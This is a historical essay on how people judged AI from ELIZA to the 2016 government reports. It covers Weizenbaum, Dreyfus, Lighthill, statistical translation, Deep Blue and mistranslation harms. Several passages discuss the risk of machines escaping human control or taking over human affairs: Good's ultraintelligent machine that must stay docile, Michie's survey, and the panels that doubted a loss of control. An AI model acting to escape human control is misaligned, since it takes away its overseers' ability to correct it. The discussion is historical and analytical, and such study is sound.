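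The lower estimate of ELIZA was a fair correction, because reading the program's rules changes what one expects it to do. A user who thinks ELIZA understands will expect it to notice contradictions, but the script shows that it discards nearly everything the user types and handles "You are very helpful" and "You are very cruel" with the same templates. Weizenbaum proposed a good test of understanding, which was whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears. ELIZA failed this test because it could only keep a conversation going.

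### What users did

Explaining ELIZA did not have the effect on users that Weizenbaum wanted. His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. He also reported that it was very hard to convince some people that ELIZA was not human. According to IEEE Spectrum, people who confided in the program still felt close to it after he explained how it worked and told them it understood nothing.

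The tendency to read understanding or feeling into a program's simple output is now called the ELIZA effect. IEEE Spectrum credits Weizenbaum with the term, though others credit the sociologist Sherry Turkle.

The evidence for the effect in the 1960s is weaker than the effect's fame suggests. Wanting privacy with the program doesn't show that a user thought it understood, since a person may also want privacy with a diary. Weizenbaum also told new users to imagine a problem, pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist and stay in that role, so some of what he saw was acting that he had asked for. In 1967 he told the story of his secretary as proof of how well the program maintained its illusion. By 1976 he had changed his opinion of much the same observations, and wrote that brief exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

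Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA mainly to study how people interpret machines, and reports that Weizenbaum's archive contains a signed outline of such experiments, which he never carried out. A team at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard did use the program for research, but considered the frequent arguments about the computer's intelligence a distraction. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied how people made sense of conversations with the computer, but never published the work.

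### Weizenbaum's warning

The 1966 paper already contained a safety argument. Weizenbaum observed that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output and, like ELIZA's users, had to judge how far to believe it. ELIZA had shown how easily a machine can create an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of credible judgement. "A certain danger lurks there," he wrote. He was worried because people trusted a program that only matched keywords, although people usually take that kind of simplicity as a reason not to worry.

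He developed the argument in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which says that computers ought not to do certain tasks, whether or not they can. One reason he gave was that nobody knew how to make computers wise, so people should not yet give them tasks that require wisdom. That reason would no longer apply if someone found a way, but he meant his other reason to be permanent. He argued that a computer learns about the world through experiences unlike those of a human life, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns.

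John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", read the book as claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum quoted page 210 of the book, where he saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He had a low opinion of ELIZA in particular, but he meant his warning to apply to much better programs too.

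Some of the dangers Weizenbaum described required better machines. He expected governments to use automatic speech recognition to monitor telephone calls. McCarthy called it "biased, baseless, false" to suggest that the Defense Department was funding speech research for this purpose. Weizenbaum replied that he had said only that governments would use the technology this way if it worked. He cited a 1975 newspaper report that the National Security Agency was already using computers to sort nearly all the cables and telex messages leaving the United States. Other dangers could arise with existing machines if the people using them did not understand them. He claimed that in Vietnam, officers who had no idea how their computers worked in effect let them choose which hamlets to bomb.

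McCarthy called the book "moralistic and incoherent", but not every AI researcher was so hostile. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, thought even readers who already understood computers could benefit from the book's challenge to sharpen their moral criteria. He was then working at Stanford on MYCIN, a program that gave medical advice.

### Colby's case for machine therapy

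The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, a friend of Weizenbaum's from Stanford, wanted to use computers for psychotherapy, which Weizenbaum came to oppose. Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) presented their own program in *A computer method of psychotherapy*, a month after the ELIZA paper. They said it needed more work before clinical use, but that if it proved beneficial, one shared computer could treat several hundred patients an hour in hospitals short of therapists. They expected human therapists to help design and run the system, and so reach far more people than by treating patients one at a time.

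Colby argued from experience. He had worked in a big public psychiatric hospital where, according to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*, patients could hope for one session with a therapist a month at best. For such patients, the realistic alternative to a machine was often nobody. In response to the charge of dehumanisation, Colby argued that the existing system dehumanised people by herding thousands of them into hospitals, and that computers might help to treat them as individuals again. The astronomer Carl Sagan also liked the idea of computer therapy, and in 1975 imagined rows of therapy terminals like telephone booths, at a few dollars a session.

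McCarthy thought machine therapy would be moral if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that one has to ask what harm the cure does. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects. Someone could have tested this, but he offered no test. Colby's claim that machine therapy benefits patients also needed a trial, and in 1966 he had none.

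Later research did not settle the matter. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) found that psychiatrists and computer scientists could not tell paranoid patients from a program that simulated paranoia. The imitation was impressive, but such a program may still be useless for treating patients. In *Talking to a computer about emotional problems* (Slack and Slack, 1977), 32 people each completed one interview with a doctor and one with a computer. The computer asked them to speak about their problems into a microphone and was not programmed to understand the answers. This design was more honest than DOCTOR's because it did not depend on people believing that the computer understood them.

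Most therapists rejected conversational programs, and *The Inhuman Computer / the Too-Human Psychotherapist* (1987) describes their rejection as understandable, despite at least twenty years of experiments with reported success. Meanwhile, home users could buy DOCTOR for their own computers. The manual for one commercial version, *ELIZA* (Bilofsky, 1981), presented the program as a way to converse with a computer and included the "psychiatrist" script. People's attachment to present-day chatbots has revived the dispute between Colby and Weizenbaum on a far larger scale.

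### The forecasts and Dreyfus's attack

While Weizenbaum was trying to lower expectations, some of the field's best-known researchers were raising them. In a 1957 speech, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Simon wrote in the 1960s that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

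None of the promised machines was built by the predicted date. The chess forecast came true thirty years late, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, attacked AI research in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a December 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. Paul Armer, who collected bad arguments against machine intelligence, had hired him. Dreyfus wrote that early success in AI regularly gave way to unexpected difficulties. He compared the optimists to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. In his view, people do not think by working through explicit rules. A chess player notices a promising area of the board without checking every move, and a listener uses context to understand an ambiguous sentence. Dreyfus thought digital computers could not do this.

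Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), an angry draft memo that separates three claims in Dreyfus's work: that computers have some limit in principle, that research had stagnated, and that existing programs were already close to the limit. Papert thought the claim about a limit was useless unless Dreyfus could say where the limit was. He also noticed that when one method failed, Dreyfus repeatedly and mistakenly concluded that no method could succeed. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry, and drew conclusions about all digital computers from how long this would take.

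Papert's best objection was that existing machines might be too small for a task, but Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times their capacity would do. Dreyfus also relied on old evidence, such as a child's victory in 1960 over a chess program that still had bugs in it. A chess program beat Dreyfus himself while one of his papers was in press.

Papert was less convincing when he defended the field's leaders. He wrote that one could more easily accuse them, and Simon in particular, of publicly underestimating their achievements and prospects. His memo is dated January 1968, two months after the ten-year chess forecast expired.

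Dreyfus was right about the forecasts and about how hard it would be to write down everyday knowledge as rules, but he was wrong about the limits of computers. Computers now play chess, recognise faces and translate languages well, all tasks that Papert listed from Dreyfus's work. They do so largely by using far more computation and, for faces and languages, by learning from examples instead of following hand-written rules.

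Papert also thought this kind of scepticism was dangerous. He sympathised with people who feared that technology threatened society and their image of themselves, but said "the steady encroachment of the computer must be faced". He called it cowardice to fill humanities departments with philosophers who assured people that computers could go no further. Like Wiener's remark about people who dismissed the dangers, this was an accusation by a participant in the argument, and Papert did not show that anyone had become complacent after reading Dreyfus.

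### Flattering names

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized his own field in the essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He objected to "wishful mnemonics", such as naming a procedure UNDERSTAND. The name assumes what the program is supposed to show, he wrote, and may mislead many people, most of all the programmer. He suggested that the programmer call the procedure G0034 instead and see whether he could convince anyone that it does some part of understanding.

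McDermott's example was the General Problem Solver, a program by Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw that solved puzzles by repeatedly reducing the difference between the current state and the goal. He thought the name had caused a lot of needless excitement, and proposed "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. Such a name helps, like Weizenbaum's explanation of ELIZA, because it makes people look at what the program does. It can also be unfair, because a procedure called G0034 might really understand something, and its dull name is not evidence that it doesn't.

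Weizenbaum made a similar complaint in a 1986 talk, part of which appears in *Dear "Computer Professionals", this is for YOU* (2022). He accused computer scientists of an "enormous affection for euphemism" when they spoke of systems that understand, see and decide. Unlike McDermott, he was mainly concerned that such words hid how the researchers' work was actually used.

### The Lighthill report

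Britain provides the clearest case of a low estimate of AI affecting its funding. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to survey the field. In his report, published in 1973, he judged that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He saw some value in automating practical tasks and in computer models of the brain. He most harshly criticized attempts to join the two by building general-purpose robots, and in a televised debate he argued that such a robot was "a mirage".

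Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. If a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, a program that looks six moves ahead has 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences to consider, and one that looks eight moves ahead has about 656 billion. Methods that work on toy problems therefore fail on large ones unless the program has enough knowledge to ignore most of the possibilities. The argument was sound as a criticism of blind search, but it did not show that better methods were impossible, and alpha-beta search could already skip many of the sequences.

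After the report, British AI research continued at only a few universities, including Edinburgh, until the government's Alvey programme brought in new money in 1983. Lighthill, an official adviser, had given his low estimate of the field directly to the council that paid for the work, and people often describe his report as the cause of the decline. But the council may already have been inclined to cut. The historian Jon Agar has found that it gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, and that throughout his career Lighthill believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems.

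American funding also fell for several reasons. The ALPAC report of 1966 had ended most government support for machine translation. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct military purpose. The amendment would have hurt speculative AI research even if no one had made a bad forecast.

### The expert-systems boom and bust

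Funding returned in the 1980s because of expert systems, which apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules that programmers collect from specialists. MYCIN, an early example from the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 evaluation on meningitis cases, outside specialists judged 65% of its recommendations acceptable, a higher share than for any of the Stanford doctors in the comparison. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used another expert system, XCON, to choose components for customers' orders, and estimated that XCON saved the company about $25 million a year.

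McCarthy showed in 1984 how little such a program's rules might cover. If someone told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of diarrhoea first. McCarthy assumed that a doctor using MYCIN would know to treat the diarrhoea too. Anyone who trusted the program because of its score on meningitis would have been in danger. This was close to the concern of Weizenbaum, whom McCarthy had fiercely criticised.

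AI's promoters were less careful. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum and McCorduck urged Americans to respond to a large Japanese computing project. The New York Review of Books pointed out that Feigenbaum had helped found two companies that sold AI software. It also quoted a passage from the book mocking people who lived in "a dream world" and got their ideas from highbrow periodicals with small circulations.

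McDermott and others warned at a 1984 conference that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, mainly because cheaper ordinary machines could now run the same programs. Companies also found large sets of rules expensive to maintain. According to McCorduck, Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office of the Pentagon's research agency that year, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding deeply. He was right about how they worked, but one such system, XCON, had saved its owner a great deal of money.

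### What happened to Good's warning

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

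Good favored building the machine, although later readers remember his condition about control. He began the paper by saying that human survival depended on building one early, and most of the paper concerns how to do so. He thought it more likely than not that someone would succeed in the twentieth century. That forecast failed as well, but the argument about what would follow does not depend on the date.

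In 1970 Good wrote that even a small chance of such a machine justified discussion, because the consequences would be so large. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, and he proposed an association for this purpose, but there is little sign that anyone founded one.

The failed forecasts probably do not explain this neglect, because it was evident before most of them had failed. In 1965, while AI funding was still growing, Good remarked that people seldom made his point outside science fiction. Not all researchers thought the danger absurd. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, and published the results in 1973. About half of those who answered considered the risk negligible, but most of the others called it substantial.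 Those who were concerned did almost no research on it, perhaps because they thought the machines were too far off or did not know how to study the control of something nobody could build.

The failed forecasts may well have made the risks of ultraintelligent machines harder to raise later. John Markoff reported in *The New York Times* in 2005 that at the field's low point some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of seeming "wild-eyed dreamers". Researchers this cautious were unlikely to apply for money to study ultraintelligent machines. This is an inference, since no known document from the period shows a funder or researcher rejecting work on such risks because earlier forecasts had failed. Any such effect was also limited to discussion of very capable machines. Weizenbaum's warnings about therapy, war and surveillance, which concerned computers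 that people already had or expected soon, got a wide hearing in 1976, three years after the Lighthill report.

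## Statistical translation and chess as "crude force", 1988–2017

The ALPAC report of 1966 ended most American government support for machine translation, after twelve years of disappointment that began with a very successful demonstration. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Roman letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed English versions almost at once. One read "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954), on the front page of *The New York Times*, reported "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the machine could store. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist who arranged the experiment with IBM, said machines might be translating in important fields in five years, perhaps three.

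The Georgetown-IBM system had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 words and stems. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explains how the rules worked. For example, the Russian stem "ugl-" can belong to a word for "coal" or a word for "angle", and a rule selected one based on the ending. The rules used only neighbouring items, and the team had written dictionary entries specifically for the sentences that most impressed the reporters. Hutchins concludes that sponsors spent too freely and asked too few questions in the following years.

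The ALPAC committee found in *Language and Machines* (1966) that no machine had produced useful translations of general scientific text without human editing, and it expected none to do so soon. In a test it cited, people reading unedited machine translations of Russian physics were 21% slower and understood 29% less than people reading human translations. The government also had more human translators than it needed. The committee was less fair when it remarked that the 1954 sentences read better than the output of later systems, since the Georgetown team had chosen those sentences to suit the program. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had translation projects.

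ALPAC was right that the existing systems were poor. It also quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who predicted that machines would translate adequately only when they could "understand" the text. Twenty years later, a group at IBM tried to translate by machine without any understanding of the text.

### Translation by counting

The group, led by Frederick Jelinek, began working on translation from French in 1987, though none of its members spoke the language. They had already used statistics to recognise speech, and Jelinek (2009) recalled in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that the basic formulas for the two tasks were identical apart from the letters used for the variables. A speech recogniser looks for the words most likely to have produced a sound. For translation, the group pretended that a French speaker had first thought of a sentence in English, and the computer looked for the English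 sentence most likely to have produced the French one.

Call the French sentence f and a possible English translation e. The computer wants the e with the highest P(e|f), the probability of e given f. By Bayes' theorem,

P(e|f) = P(e) × P(f|e) / P(f).

P(f) is the same for every candidate, so the computer can ignore it and choose the e that makes P(e) × P(f|e) largest. P(e) measures how likely e is as an English sentence. P(f|e) measures how likely a translator is to write f when given e.

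Suppose the French sentence is "Il a faim", which is literally "He has hunger". With made-up numbers, the computer might compare two candidates like this:

| English candidate e | P(e) | P(f\|e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has hunger | 0.0000001 | 0.20 | 0.00000002 |
| He is hungry | 0.000004 | 0.05 | 0.0000002 |

"He has hunger" fits the French better word for word, but English speakers hardly ever say it, so "He is hungry" scores ten times higher without anyone having to write a rule for the phrase. The same calculation can also favor a less accurate translation because it is more common in English.

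The program learned both probabilities from text. For P(e), it counted how often each English word followed the one before it, an early form of next-token prediction. Brown, Cocke and colleagues tested a version that used the two preceding words in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990). They took 38 short sentences apart and had the model put the words back in order. It restored 24 exactly and kept the meaning of another eight. One of the other six came out as "In our missions research organization has two."

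For P(f|e), the group used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which the law requires in both languages. A program matched about three million pairs of sentences, but the data didn't show which French word went with which English one. The computer started by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. It used these probabilities to calculate how likely each possible matching of words was, recalculated the probabilities from the matchings, and repeated the process. Each repetition raised the probabilities for words that often appeared together in paired sentences. The model also learned how many French words an English word usually produces, and where in the sentence they tend to go. For "not", the most likely number was two, and "ne" and "pas" were by far the most likely words.

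The model gave "bravo" a 99.2% probability as the French translation of "hear", and gave "entendre", the ordinary French verb, only 0.5%. English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" to show approval, while French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" The model had learned how people used the word in parliament but nothing about hearing, so it would have been bad at translating a sentence about hearing a noise.

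For the translation test, Brown and colleagues limited the system to the 1,000 most common English words in the proceedings and gave it 73 new French sentences from the same source. Four translations (5%) matched the official version exactly, and 18 (25%) had the same meaning in slightly different words. Another 13 (18%) were legitimate translations of the French that differed in meaning from the official version. The group counted these 35 as reasonable, a success rate of 48%. Of the rest, 11 made sense in English but mistranslated the French, and 27 were ungrammatical, such as "You need of the whole benefits available." Correcting the output took about 60% fewer keystrokes than typing the translations from scratch.

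These were modest results on an easy task, and the group graded them itself. The group acknowledged that its program treated "tall" and "taller" as unrelated words and ignored the structure of sentences, and it hoped to add grammar later.

### "The crude force of computers is not science"

In 1988 the group had sent its first results to Coling, a major conference on computational linguistics. Jelinek ended his lecture with part of an anonymous review of the submission, dated 1 March. The reviewer wrote that the statistical approach, first suggested in 1949, had been "universally recognized as mistaken by 1950", and added, "The crude force of computers is not science."

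Jelinek called this a rejection, but the organisers accepted *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988), which appeared in that year's proceedings. Way reports in *A critique of Statistical Machine Translation* that Peter Brown still had the review on his office wall after 14 years in finance.

The reviewer confused whether the method could work with whether it was science. Only tests could show whether counting would produce good translations, and an opinion from 1950 was weak evidence because computers had since become about 100,000 times faster and large collections of text had become available. Whether the work was science depends partly on the definition of science and doesn't affect how well the program translates.

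Brown met more hostility when he spoke at a translation conference the same year. Pierre Isabelle, who was there, told Way that people shook their heads and grunted in disbelief, and that few if any could follow the technical part in depth. Isabelle also remembered Brown saying that statistics was about to eradicate rule-based translation, which Brown denied. Another researcher recalled that a Belgian team had laughed the method off as a rehash of word-for-word translation, and thought this was probably fair at the time. The description was reasonable for the 1988 system but not for what the method later became.

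Yorick Wilks, who had spent many years on systems that represent meaning explicitly, had studied the statistical method carefully. In *Stone Soup and the French Room* (1994), he granted that it had done better than many sceptics had thought possible. But in tests supervised by the Pentagon's research agency, it did significantly worse than SYSTRAN, an older system with hand-written rules, and its quality varied more. According to Wilks, pure statistics levelled off at translating about 40% of sentences acceptably, and IBM then added dictionaries and grammatical information. He compared this to the folk tale in which a man claims to make soup from a stone, but other people provide everything that gives it flavour.

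Wilks gave several reasons to expect limited results from statistical translation. The language model used only three words at a time, but words often depend on others further away. Few languages had large collections of translated text. He also doubted that statistics could handle sentences like "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall". Someone translating this into a language with grammatical gender may need to know that "several" means the women, which readers infer from knowing that people who are shot often fall. Wilks could not imagine a serious statistical method getting that right, or producing summaries and answering questions. He wrote that generating whole novels would be trivial for a model that could use chains of 75,000 words instead of three, but he thought such chains impractical.

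Wilks was right about counting word triples, and that nobody could simply count longer and longer chains. But he was wrong about how far systems that learn from text could go. Large language models now do all the things he listed, and many can take in far more than 75,000 words at once. They learn internal representations that let them treat similar contexts alike, even when the exact words are new. Wilks had insisted that good translation would need representations of knowledge, and in a sense it did, but linguists didn't have to write them. He had also seen how he might be wrong, warning that almost any pattern in language will show up in the statistics if there is enough text.

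Wilks wrote that the work upset language researchers because they feared that all their cherished rules and structures "may be just fluff", unconnected to how language really works. Researchers who feared this had a reason to hope that the statistical method would fail, but that doesn't make their technical objections wrong.

### Chomsky and Norvig on prediction

Statistical methods dominated translation research by the 2000s, and critics increasingly argued about whether their success amounted to understanding. At an MIT symposium in 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky said that the statistical study of language had adopted a notion of success new in the history of science, "approximating unanalyzed data". He compared it to replacing a physics department with a computer that analyses endless videos of what happens outside the window. The computer might predict the next scene better than any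 physicist, but nobody would have learned any physics from it.

Peter Norvig, Google's research director, replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He agreed that engineering success is not the sole aim of science, but considered such success evidence that a model has got something right. He also agreed that nobody can understand a model by reading billions of numbers, but argued that researchers can learn from where it succeeds and fails, and from how it improves with more data.

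Part of the dispute was about what statistical models can do. In 1957 Chomsky pointed out that English speakers had never encountered "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" or the same words in reverse order, although only the first is grammatical. He argued that statistics about past sentences therefore could not tell them apart. Norvig later trained a crude model on books published between 1800 and 1954, before Chomsky's example existed, and it assigned the grammatical sentence about 10,000 times the probability of the reversed one.

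Another of Chomsky's arguments holds up better. English requires "she never fiddles" but "I never fiddle", however many times the speaker inserts "ever" before the verb. With enough repetitions, a model that predicts each word from only the last few no longer has the subject available when it must choose the verb form. Chomsky treated this as a limit of all statistical models. Norvig accepted that the limit was real, but pointed out that it applies only to models that use so few of the preceding words.

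Norvig's essay also illustrates what Chomsky wanted from a theory. When n justices of the US Supreme Court all shake hands with one another, there are n(n − 1)/2 handshakes. A table of the answers for zero to nine justices describes the facts just as accurately as the formula, but if Congress adds a tenth justice, only the formula gives the answer, 45.

Chomsky was right that a prediction can succeed without explaining anything, though as Norvig correctly argued, that doesn't make it less successful. People who rely on a system mostly need to know whether their case resembles the ones it learned from. IBM's translation table for "hear" was accurate for speech in the Canadian parliament, but it would not have covered a patient saying "I can't hear".

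### Deep Blue's brute force

People also explained Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in May 1997 as "just brute force". The machine had 480 special chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second on average, while *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) put the human rate at two a second. Deep Blue used alpha-beta search, as Stockfish does, and did not play the way people do.

But speed was only part of the explanation. The designers had learned from an earlier machine that the deeper a program searches, the more selective it should be, so Deep Blue followed some lines of play much further than others. Its chips scored positions using ideas from chess books and corrections for weaknesses the team had found in computer play. By about 2001, in the reigning world champion's judgement, the commercial program Fritz played better than Deep Blue had, even though it ran on a slower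 machine, a laptop with no special chips.

IBM itself encouraged a low opinion of Deep Blue. *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (1997) reports that IBM's website answered "no" to that question, apparently because IBM took AI to mean the simulation of human intelligence. Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997) also describe IBM as reluctant to discuss Deep Blue's "knowledge" in public. In the mailing-list discussion *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, someone quoted an article that called the machine less intelligent than the stupidest person. A contributor replied that this was like denying that the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew because it was not much like a bird.

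Experts who knew how chess machines worked still misjudged how good they would soon be. After Kasparov beat Deep Blue in their first match in February 1996, Drew McDermott, who had warned in the 1970s against giving programs flattering names, told his students that computers would need many years to challenge the best humans. They did so fifteen months later, as McDermott (1997) admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, though his mistake endangered nobody.

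### Relying on the translations

Translation programs were different because people acted on what they produced. Google began offering free statistical translation in 2006. It began replacing this method with neural networks in late 2016, and Facebook had finished the same change by August 2017. The new systems wrote more fluent sentences, but some experts still considered them superficial. In *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave Google's program a sentence about a couple who had "his car and her car". The program translated this as "sa voiture et sa voiture", which loses the difference because French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner.

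Two doctors, Patil and Davies, tested the older statistical version of Google Translate for a 2014 paper in the *BMJ*. They took ten sentences that doctors might need to say to patients or their families, used it to translate them into 26 languages, and asked native speakers to translate the results back. Of the 260 translations, 110 (42%) were wrong. The error rate was 26% for western European languages and 55% for the two African languages. In Polish, a sentence about a husband donating his organs became one about him donating his tools. The Swahili translation of "Your child is fitting" (having a seizure) meant that the child was dead. The Swahili error is more dangerous because, unlike the Polish one, it makes sense, so the parents would have no reason to question it.

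Accuracy has improved a great deal since then. In a 2019 study, Khoong and colleagues tested Google's neural system on instructions for patients leaving an emergency department. It translated 92% of sentences correctly into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. They judged that 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could cause significant harm. Large language models have improved on such systems, and their translations between widely used languages are now often hard to tell from a professional's. They do less well in languages with little digital text, including the languages of many refugees.

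The best-known arrest over a mistranslation came in October 2017. A Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself leaning against a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement and released him a few hours later. *Haaretz* reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The causal link is unusually clear, because the mistranslation gave the police their grounds for suspicion and any Arabic reader could have corrected it. The bulldozer probably made the error more believable, since attackers had used such vehicles before.

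A month earlier, a Kansas state trooper had used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car, and found about 14 pounds of drugs. Read literally, the Spanish was closer to "Can I find the car?" In 2018 a federal judge excluded the evidence because the government had not shown that the driver understood what he was agreeing to.

Mistakes in asylum cases can have worse consequences. ProPublica reported in 2019 that a manual used by the US immigration agency told officers to translate refugees' social media posts with free online services, although Google said its service was not meant to replace human translators. It is not known whether anyone was refused entry because of this. Rest of World described a clearer case in 2023, in which a judge had rejected an Afghan woman's claim because she said in interviews that she had gone through an event alone, while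 her written statement seemed to mention other people. A translator later found that an automatic tool had changed "I" to "we".

These people could not check the translations they relied on. A reader who doesn't know the original language can judge only whether a translation sounds right, and translation programs are good at producing fluent sentences. IBM's formula helps produce them because P(e) is higher for ordinary English, whether or not it is faithful to the French. Neural systems use a different formula, but they can also write a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

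Few records show what the officers and officials believed about the software. They may have overestimated it, or they may have used it because an interpreter was expensive or hours away. No evidence suggests that anyone skipped a check because experts had called machine translation crude. The sceptics underestimated how good statistical translation could become, which probably lost its researchers some support but led to no known accident.

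The sceptics' view could prevent harm where it was right. A hospital that knows a program can produce fluent sentences with the wrong meaning has good reason to have a person check them. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical texts. The case for the rule holds even if machines usually translate well, because a system that is nearly always right can still wrongly tell parents that their child is dead.

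## Deep learning and official advice on long-term risk, 2009–2019

Neural networks had changed other parts of AI before Google adopted them for translation in 2016. A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes a new number on to the next layer. To train it, a program compares the network's output with the correct answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. In a contest to label photographs, the best program's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one.

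These successes revived I. J. Good's question about machines that surpass people at everything. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that such machines could be catastrophic, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk issued similar warnings. Professional bodies and the American government published formal advice on the matter at a time when official advisers thought such machines were far off.

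### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

The first such advice came before deep learning became widespread. In 2008, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked a panel of leading researchers to study the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about AI's long-term future. Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The panel was also sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale.

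The two chairs gave little argument for this beyond the pace of research. The panel had met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of modifying genes, during a moratorium on some of their experiments. Horvitz and Selman saw no such urgency in AI, which had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that AI researchers found somewhat disappointing.

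The panel wanted scientists to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, and to turn attention to shorter-term problems. Yet it also recommended more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some members wanted technical work on how likely an intelligence explosion was. It advised preparing for criminal uses of AI "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Bostrom and others later called for the same approach to superintelligence.

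In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the panel had felt "no high urgency for immediate action", and that the warnings had come from outside the field and seemed alarmist. He wrote that five years later many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work. They were right to respond to new evidence, but slow progress had only been a reason to think the danger was distant.

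### Two reports in the autumn of 2016

The Asilomar meeting led to a permanent project at Stanford University, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, whose first report was *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). Its 17 authors considered how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030 and left out military uses. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They reasoned that nobody had built a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to do so soon, and that every existing system was specialised for one task and had taken years of work.

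The panel went further in its overview, writing that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". It gave no argument for the claim that such robots were probably impossible. It also worried that fear could slow AI down or drive it underground, and so impede work on safety.

Its recommendations were nevertheless fairly demanding. It called for technical experts at all levels of government, partly because untrained officials might take the industry's word that a system was safe. It also recommended legal protection for outsiders who test companies' systems and more money for research on AI's effects on society. It opposed regulating "AI" as a single category, because the risks differ so much between uses such as driving and lending.

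The White House published its own report in October, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The Council concluded that long-term worries about a superintelligent "General AI" "should have little impact on current policy". It believed that General AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away. In the covering letter, two of President Obama's advisers called it "very unlikely" within 20 years.

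The Council's main argument, which did not depend on these dates, was that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified. It considered the best preparation for speculative risks to be dealing with present problems of security, privacy and safety, while also investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. It recommended that officials watch for milestones on the way to General AI, that agencies test systems used for important decisions about people, and that the profession develop "a mature field of AI safety engineering".

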